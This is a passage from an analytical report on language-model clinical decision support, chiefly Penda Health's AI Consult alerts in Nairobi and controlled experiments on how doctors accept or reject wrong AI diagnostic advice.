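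ASHABot would be harder to expand. The study had 15 nurse-midwives for 20 community workers, while a local health sector in the same district usually has five to seven for 25 to 30. Each nurse-midwife would have to supply more than three times as many answers, and even with the study's generous ratio, they produced only 19 combined answers. A better knowledge base would reduce the number of forwarded questions, but the answers that ASHABot gives with confidence would still go unchecked.

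Correcting a knowledge base cannot reduce the work of responding to suicidal users, because each person needs individual attention. Sona's second group generated 284 alerts from 650 people in 30 days. At that rate, a service with 100,000 users would receive about 1,460 alerts a day. If each alert took a clinician 20 minutes, the service would need about 60 clinicians working eight-hour shifts every day. A typical service might need fewer, because the researchers recruited this group for symptoms of depression or anxiety.

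*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. A 20-minute call to each would take 400,000 hours, the full working week of 10,000 clinicians. Many countries could not supply their share of clinicians, because nearly half of the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 residents, according to *Between Help and Harm*. A company could reserve calls for the most urgent cases, but its software would then have to rank people by risk, and chatbots have performed worst on intermediate risk.

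## Colour-coded alerts to clinicians in Nairobi

Doctors check the model's answers in CataractBot, but at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, a model checks the clinicians' work. The software, called AI Consult, reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and raises an alert when it finds a possible mistake. The clinician then decides whether to act.

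Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of medical training and a one-year supervised internship. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe independently, often without a doctor nearby to ask. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda first tried to support them with fixed rules. Reminders for some common conditions, along with other quality improvement efforts, raised adherence to guidelines from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. But the rules could not cover the wide range of patients' problems, so Penda turned to a language model.

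### A first version used on request

Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. A clinician clicked a button in the record system, chose a type of feedback and received a written response from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, according to usage logs analysed in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026). Korom and colleagues put its reach at about 60%.

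Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed and observed 42 staff. Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, and some used it only for complex or unclear cases. Any tool that people have to ask for help has this weakness, because a clinician who is wrongly sure of a diagnosis sees no reason to use it. A model that escalates only when it is uncertain has the same problem.

Staff also lost confidence when the advice did not fit Kenya. The model recommended medicines that were unavailable there and tests that the clinics rarely did, and it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Slow internet connections delayed its responses. Clinicians rated only 31% of the responses and gave a thumbs up to 99.5% of those.

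In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used this version. The physicians compared the clinician's first note, the model's advice and the final note. They found a safety concern in 37% of the first notes, most often an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of visits, and in 362 visits they kept to a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

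The model's advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and at least part of it appeared in the final note in 67 of them. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Both figures may partly reflect a reluctance to revise a plan. When the researchers re-examined the 37 cases with major concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could follow such advice by leaving the note unchanged, whereas following good advice usually meant changing it.

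Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice. The study covered only the longest type of response, which accounted for about 15% of use, so the shorter summaries that clinicians preferred may have had a different effect.

Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, a result OpenAI repeats in its account of the project. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

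### How the alerts work

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. Whenever a clinician fills in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on, the record system sends the information entered so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician has to do |
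|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red | Critical concern | A pop-up message | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

A clinician who acknowledges a red alert can still leave the decision unchanged. The three levels are meant to limit alert fatigue.

Yellow alerts can also lead to serious diagnoses. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

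Penda had to change the timing of the alerts to make them useful. In early tests, the model checked the record only when the clinician sent the patient to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The model now checks each field as the clinician leaves it, so the warning appears while the plan is still easy to change.

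Penda set the severity thresholds by giving the model definitions and examples of each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, trigger a red alert, which works as a clarification prompt to the clinician. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered many red alerts. Korom and colleagues considered these warnings reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to document far more than they were used to. Penda therefore relaxed the threshold, giving up some valid warnings so that clinicians would take the others seriously.

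Smaller faults also affected whether clinicians used the tool. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of the unfinished note, which could produce another red alert. Clinicians also used to wait after completing a field because they could not tell whether a warning was coming. The green tick showed them that the check had finished and they could continue.

### A study of nearly 40,000 visits

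Penda gave the new version to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The study included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, though their two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main analysis covers March onward, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

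| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together, these figures imply that about 35% of diagnoses and 57% of treatment plans contained an error without the tool, and that about 29% and 49% still did with it.

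These high rates partly reflect a demanding standard, and the physicians rating the visits often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was not far above chance (0.22, where 1 is perfect). This disagreement makes the size of the benefit uncertain, but it should affect both groups of clinicians about equally.

A more serious concern is that the physicians judged care from the written record. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study those using it typically wrote notes of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore have been better note-taking. GPT-4.1's ratings of the records showed 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while the physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may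 have adapted their notes to suit a language model.

About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinician did not. Chance could explain the difference, and more than 60% of patients did not respond. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those prescribed an inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so than those prescribed only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had wanted the medicine.

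OpenAI, which makes the model and so had a commercial interest in the study, funded the work, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis. Of the 18 authors, ten worked at Penda and seven at OpenAI. Random assignment and blinded ratings offer some protection against bias, but an independent trial was still needed.

### Alerts left in red

To see whether clinicians acted on the alerts, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check of at least one part of the record was red. Suppose a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a cold and receives a red alert. If the clinician removes the antibiotic, the model checks again and will probably return yellow or green. If the clinician acknowledges the alert but changes nothing, the visit counts as left in red.

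AI Consult also ran for the comparison group, recording alerts without displaying them, so Penda could see how many visits would end with a red alert if clinicians received no warning.

At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda reviewed the alerts and found that they were generally sound. It could not tell from the left-in-red rate alone whether clinicians had not seen an alert, had not read it or had decided not to act on it, but it found several practical causes. Responses had become too slow to be useful because many clinicians were using the system at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, so the patient might already have collected the medicine when the alert appeared.

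Penda's developers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, managers and experienced colleagues also encouraged clinicians to use the alerts:

- Colleagues at each clinic who used the tool well coached others every week.
- Training sessions covered real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert.
- Clinicians learned to complete the record while the patient was still with them.
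- Each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and their ranking among their peers.
- Managers publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

The rate among clinicians with the tool fell to 20%, while the comparison group stayed at 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was also larger from March (13%) than in the first month (4%), although the confidence intervals overlap. Penda improved the software and began coaching at around the same time, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. The best tenth of clinicians reached a rate of zero, but the rate among those who left the most alerts in red rose again towards the end.

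Clinicians with the tool also came to trigger fewer initial red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, which is plausible, though clinicians could have learned to write notes that avoided red alerts as well as to treat patients better.

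The same problem affects the left-in-red rate once managers use it as a target. A clinician might clear an alert by adding a sentence to the note without examining the patient again. Still, the final colour did carry information about the quality of care, as the physicians' ratings show:

| Final colour for that part of the record | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
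|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The panel judged that a third of the treatment plans whose final colour was green contained an error. The green tick lets a busy clinician move on, but it could also encourage automation bias if the clinician takes it as proof that the plan is right. For tests, the final colour was not clearly related to the error rate.

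### The deaths during the study

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the 2025 study, two of them about deaths. One of the patients who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, whose clinician was in the comparison group. AI Consult had generated several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them.

The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. Several red alerts recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The infant died early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably and the system did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them. Korom and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the clinician had seen the warnings.

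Sofi writes in iAfrica that multiple red alerts "were ignored" in one of the cases, but the evidence does not establish this. The reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts, but they were judging two cases in hindsight. The infant's death is at least as much reason to worry about unreliable software as about inattentive staff.

Korom and colleagues found no report in which the model's advice created a new danger. In three reports, the model failed to prevent harm, including one in which it did not flag a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

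### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether the alerts improved patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

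The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing whether the clinical officer had the tool.

| Result | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
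| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

Before adjustment, failures were slightly more common with the tool. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this means the estimated risk was about 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

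The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions if the two groups treat different mixes of patients. This invented example has two clinics, one of which sees sicker people:

| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

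The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic where failures are common. Adjusting for clinic means comparing clinicians within the same clinic and then combining the results.

The trial's patients were unevenly spread in a similar way. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. This imbalance probably explains much of the reversal, but that is not certain because the researchers did not publish failure rates for each clinic. They estimated that the tool did better at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

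The Michigan Public article reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and adds that it was not statistically significant. The 23% is an adjusted estimate. Treatment failed for eight more patients with the tool than without it, though readers of the article could easily conclude that it failed for fewer. In absolute terms, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so the result is also compatible with no benefit or a small harm.

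The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the reporter that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so even a tool that prevents mistakes may barely change the failure rate.

The family physicians did rate the clinical records more highly when officers had the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. These ratings are presumably the basis for the title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But the trial found no clear difference in more specific measures of care, such as correct antibiotic use or the diagnosis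 and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but the tool may have improved the officers' notes more than the care they gave.

There were 33 serious adverse events across both groups, including six deaths, and reviewers linked none of them to the tool. The trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

The trial's timing may also have hidden some of the benefit. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used the alerts and received coaching on them only days earlier. If they had learned to avoid common mistakes, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

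### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial also provides the best evidence on whether clinicians act on correct warnings. The six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

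It would be wrong to conclude that clinicians ignored seven in ten alerts. The counts in the trial's flow diagram show that most of the unjustified decisions were cases in which the officer had followed part of the advice:

| How far the officer followed the alert | Justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Not at all | 18 | 214 | 232 |
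| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues do not define partial adherence. An alert might recommend measuring a child's oxygen level, stopping an antibiotic and arranging a follow-up visit. An officer who arranged the follow-up but did not measure the oxygen would have missed the most urgent problem, but could still count as partially adherent. So could an officer who measured the oxygen but skipped the follow-up, and the published figures do not separate the two cases.

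The clearest evidence of under-reliance is therefore the 232 alerts that officers did not follow at all. The physicians thought the officer had a good reason in only 18 of these cases. Under-reliance was also common across the whole sample. At least 634 of the 918 sound alerts (69%) must have led to an unjustified decision, even if all 82 neutral or unsafe alerts did too. The physicians found only 15 cases in which an officer was wrong to follow an alert fully, so following bad advice was a much smaller problem here.

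These judgements are limited because the physicians worked from records and had not met the patients. An officer might have known that a patient could not afford a test, or might have followed the advice without writing it down. The physicians also assessed the model's advice in the same review, which may have made it harder for them to see why an officer had chosen something else.

Some clinicians' comments in the 2025 study suggest why they resisted certain alerts. One said the model flagged injections in red even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Another said it treated a single dose given at the clinic as an incomplete treatment plan. Clinicians also complained of too many prompts and recommendations that kept changing.

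Njeri told the reporter that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, although they were seldom wrong. A correct alert can be unhelpful if the clinician already knows the information or if the recommendation matters little for that patient. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, and at that pace such alerts can cause alert fatigue.

The trial added no incentives for clinicians to act on the alerts and no way to enforce them. In the 2025 study, by contrast, Penda coached clinicians and compared their rates from March onwards. This difference suggests that someone has to follow up on what clinicians do, as well as making them acknowledge a warning. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 2025 study counted visits that ended in red, whereas the trial's physicians judged individual alerts.

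Penda could ask clinicians who leave an alert red to choose a reason, such as "test unavailable" or "patient declined". Managers could then tell sensible decisions from neglected warnings, and developers could correct alerts that were often wrong. But entering a reason takes time, and clinicians might start following bad advice to avoid the question.

Penda could also escalate visits that end in red to a senior clinician. It records more than 1,000 visits a day, so if 20% still ended in red, there would be about 200 cases a day to review, or 12 to 13 per clinic. That is probably too many to review while the patients wait. Penda could limit escalation to a few dangerous findings, such as low oxygen in an infant, and require a call to a senior colleague before the patient leaves the clinic.

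## Experiments that give doctors wrong advice on purpose

Clinicians in Nairobi often ignored correct alerts and rarely followed bad ones. Clinic records are a poor guide to how often clinicians follow bad advice, because someone first has to establish that the advice was bad. Researchers can measure this more directly by giving doctors cases with known diagnoses, supplying wrong advice on some of them, and counting how often the doctors accept it.

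The measured effect of wrong advice depends on the comparison. If doctors are right in 70% of cases on their own, 85% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice, the gap between correct and wrong advice is 30 points. Only 15 of those points are harm from the wrong advice. The other 15 are the benefit that correct advice would have brought. Researchers need a group that works without advice to separate the two, and many of these experiments lack one.

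### AI-trained physicians in Pakistan

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources.

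The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive six unaltered GPT-4o recommendations and another 22 to receive six with errors inserted into three. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The reasoning score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

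| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. If they cover all six vignettes, and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the physicians' first choice was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The others never saw the wrong advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

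No group worked without GPT-4o, so some of the fall reflects missing help. The trial also had no untrained physicians, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. The trial therefore shows that the course did not prevent automation bias, but not whether the course reduced it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, does not show this either, because all 60 participants were also trained.

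A course can teach physicians that GPT-4o makes mistakes, but they still have to work through the case themselves to find out which of six recommendations is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, which would explain why a general course offers limited protection. Physicians may also be tempted to accept a plausible answer because they have an average of 12.5 minutes per case.

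### A voice assistant that made its own mistakes

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied errors that a model made by itself. Thirteen family physicians from Madrid's regional health service each held 20 spoken consultations with a patient simulated by GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

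In 140 of the 260 consultations, selected at random, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120 it ran in the background without showing anything. This let the researchers measure how often physicians agreed with suggestions they had never seen.

The assistant helped overall. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it. But its main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations (38%). The table shows how often the physician's first diagnosis matched the suggestion:

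| Assistant's suggestion | Physician saw it | Physician did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

When the suggestion was wrong, physicians had about twice the adjusted odds of making the same mistake if they saw it than if it was hidden, but chance could explain the difference (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). Physicians working alone made the same mistakes in 40% of comparable consultations. Without the hidden suggestions as a control, the assistant might have seemed responsible for all 29 shared mistakes.

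Seeing the assistant's suggestion raised physicians' agreement with it by about 18 percentage points when it was right and 16 when it was wrong. They apparently did not become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but they still benefited because most of the suggestions were right.

The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. Both figures are exaggerated because the researchers ranked difficulty by how the unassisted physicians had performed. A case those physicians did badly on by chance would be ranked as hard, and the assistant would then appear to help more than it did. A loss on easy cases is still plausible, because a wrong suggestion can distract a doctor from an obvious diagnosis. Some of the researchers worked for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

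### Reasoning that supports a wrong answer

Doctors might notice a model's mistake if they could read its reasoning. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. The participants were 28 physicians at West China Hospital, ranging from doctors who had just finished residency to consultant haematologists. Each physician reviewed the admission records of five patients, each with a different rare blood disease.

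The physicians diagnosed each case three times: on their own, after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and after reading the model's step-by-step reasoning. The errors were again the model's own. In a separate test on 158 records, o1-preview was the best of seven models, but its ten suggestions left out the right disease about 30% of the time.

ChatGPT's output helped the less experienced physicians but did not significantly help specialists. When the list of diseases omitted the correct one, the physicians often did no better than before and sometimes did worse. Reading the reasoning before giving their final answer did not solve this problem.

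A list without the right disease offers little help, so a lack of improvement is not in itself harm. A decline is more worrying because it means a physician gave up a better answer. The reasoning is a weak safeguard because it supports the diagnoses on the list, and a reader could find every step sensible without noticing that a disease was missing. But all the physicians saw the list first, so the study cannot show whether the reasoning would have been more useful without the list.

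### Experience in the specialty

Knowledge of the specialty may protect doctors from wrong advice better than knowledge of AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written reports of fictional breast scans. ChatGPT-4 Turbo generated the reports, and two radiologists checked them. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were more advanced and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

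Each report included an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a short interpretation. Every case existed in one version with a suitable estimate and another with an estimate that was 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw only one version, then chose between routine screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging and a biopsy. The table shows how often they chose correctly:

| Residents | Cases | Correct AI estimate | Wrong AI estimate |
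|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | All | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage | Cancer | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced | All | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced | Cancer | 88.0% | 96.0% |

The early-stage residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the correct ones. The advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a 1 and the correct ones a 5. The less experienced group may have sensed a problem without knowing enough about breast imaging to act on it.

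Each group had only ten residents, so the size of this difference is uncertain. The residents also read written findings instead of looking at scans, which probably made it easier for the advanced group to reject a wrong estimate.

Experience offered less protection in an earlier experiment with real mammograms, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. The researchers made up the suggested ratings, without using a language model, and told 27 radiologists that the ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

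Doctors may respond to human advice in much the same way. In another experiment that the review describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Explanation formats

A useful countermeasure should make doctors accept wrong advice less often without making them reject correct advice more often. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report figures for both in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without advice or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. GPT-4 made the errors itself; the researchers did not plant them.

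| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Accepted a right diagnosis | Accepted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses with short justifications | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

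The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

The list of five was the worst format on both counts. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. This could also have affected the physicians in Yu and colleagues' study, who saw ten diagnoses.

Compared with a bare diagnosis, step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more likely to accept right diagnoses, but not clearly less likely to accept wrong ones. Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Even that comparison is uncertain, because GPT-4 was wrong on four cases with step-by-step reasoning and seven with a list, and some of those cases may have been easier to get right. When the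 researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

### Other countermeasures

Doctors who commit to an answer before they see the advice can compare the two. Strong and colleagues' pilot on spinal scans and the blood disease study both asked doctors to do this. But neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they do not show that committing first made doctors less likely to accept wrong advice.

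Doctors who commit to an answer before seeing advice may also be less likely to accept the advice when it is correct. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software helped doctors significantly if it made suggestions before they had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all afterwards. However, the less experienced physicians in China still benefited from ChatGPT's suggestions after giving their own answers.

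None of these experiments compared advice with and without a confidence score, but the breast-imaging study does show that a precise number can mislead doctors when it is wrong. A confidence score could reduce acceptance of wrong advice if it were usually low when the model was mistaken. However, a high score would make a wrong answer more persuasive, and a low score could lead doctors to reject a right one.

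The experiments did not test warnings either. Signal detection theory suggests that a general warning would make doctors reject right advice more often, as well as wrong advice. The warning's effect may also fade, as it did among ASHABot's users.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study of biased diagnostic software in which two thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased against certain groups of patients. Telling clinicians about such bias would be sensible, but the results from Pakistan suggest it would not be enough.

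The physicians in Pakistan who received unaltered advice chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, so the course had not made them reject good advice in general. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course changed how often physicians accepted correct or wrong advice. The evidence for specialist training is better because the advanced radiology residents resisted wrong estimates and still did well with correct ones. But that training takes years, and the residents had not been randomly assigned to it.

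### How far the results carry over

One group in Pakistan received recommendations that were wrong half the time, and about half of the estimates in the breast-imaging study were wrong. Models in use are usually much more accurate. In the Nairobi trial, for example, physicians faulted only about 4% of the red alerts. The experiments show that doctors are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how many patients it would harm.

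Researchers plant many errors because rare ones are hard to study. If only 2% of the recommendations had been wrong, 44 physicians with six cases each would have seen about five errors in total.

Frequent errors in an experiment may also make doctors unusually alert, in which case they would miss a larger share of errors in a clinic. If a model is wrong in half of cases and doctors accept 30% of its errors, they would accept 15 wrong answers per 100 patients. If a better model is wrong in 2% of cases but doctors trust it enough to accept 60% of its errors, they would accept 1.2 per 100. Patients would be safer with the better model, although doctors would catch a smaller share of its errors.

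Most of the experiments test wrong statements, but a system can also mislead a doctor by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British readers examined 60 breast scans with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The AI was not a language model, and the test contained an artificially high number of errors, but the finding is still relevant to the green tick in Penda's tool.

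Vignettes also don't involve a real patient. A doctor in a clinic can repeat an examination, order a test or ask a relative what happened, and faces the consequences of a mistake. These differences could make doctors more careful, but interruptions and a full waiting room could make them less so.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers checked whether physicians copied from the chatbot, PreA. A classifier could barely distinguish physicians' notes from consultations with and without PreA. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content, but it is weaker than that, because copying would have changed the notes little if PreA and the physicians usually agreed. The similarity between the notes also does not show what happened when PreA was wrong.

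A doctor can benefit from advice without simply accepting or rejecting it. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a wrong diagnosis might still remind a doctor to order a test that reveals the right one. An experiment that scored only agreement would record that the doctor succeeded and the model failed, even though the model's advice helped.

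### When overruling the model lowers accuracy

Human review depends on people checking AI output effectively and consistently. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, notes that they do not always do so. Some researchers argue that letting doctors overrule a model that is more accurate than they are can make care worse.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known evidence, a trial by Goh and colleagues in which fifty US physicians worked through complex vignettes with or without GPT-4. The median reasoning score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Physicians with access to the model therefore gained little from its better performance. The trial did not establish why, but they may have rejected correct suggestions or written poor prompts.

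A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited in an August 2026 article in Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. The article attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to overrule an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. Roughly three quarters of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's drafts also made its diagnoses worse more often than they improved them.

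Spitzer and colleagues' results show how a good reviewer can still lower accuracy. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases and more accurate than the radiologists who used it. The radiologists rejected 70% of its wrong diagnoses and no more than about 9% of its right ones. For them to end up below 80%, they must have found the correct diagnosis in fewer than about 37% of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong:

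**0.8 × 9.2% ÷ 0.2 = 36.8%**

In nearly half or more of the cases where doctors rightly rejected the advice, they replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. A doctor who recognises a wrong answer may not know the right one, so escalating the case to a specialist or ordering another test would often be better than guessing.

The problem could grow if doctors lose skills by relying on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, their detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two short periods and had no control group, so other changes may explain the fall. If doctors are losing skill, they will also become worse at judging when to overrule the software.

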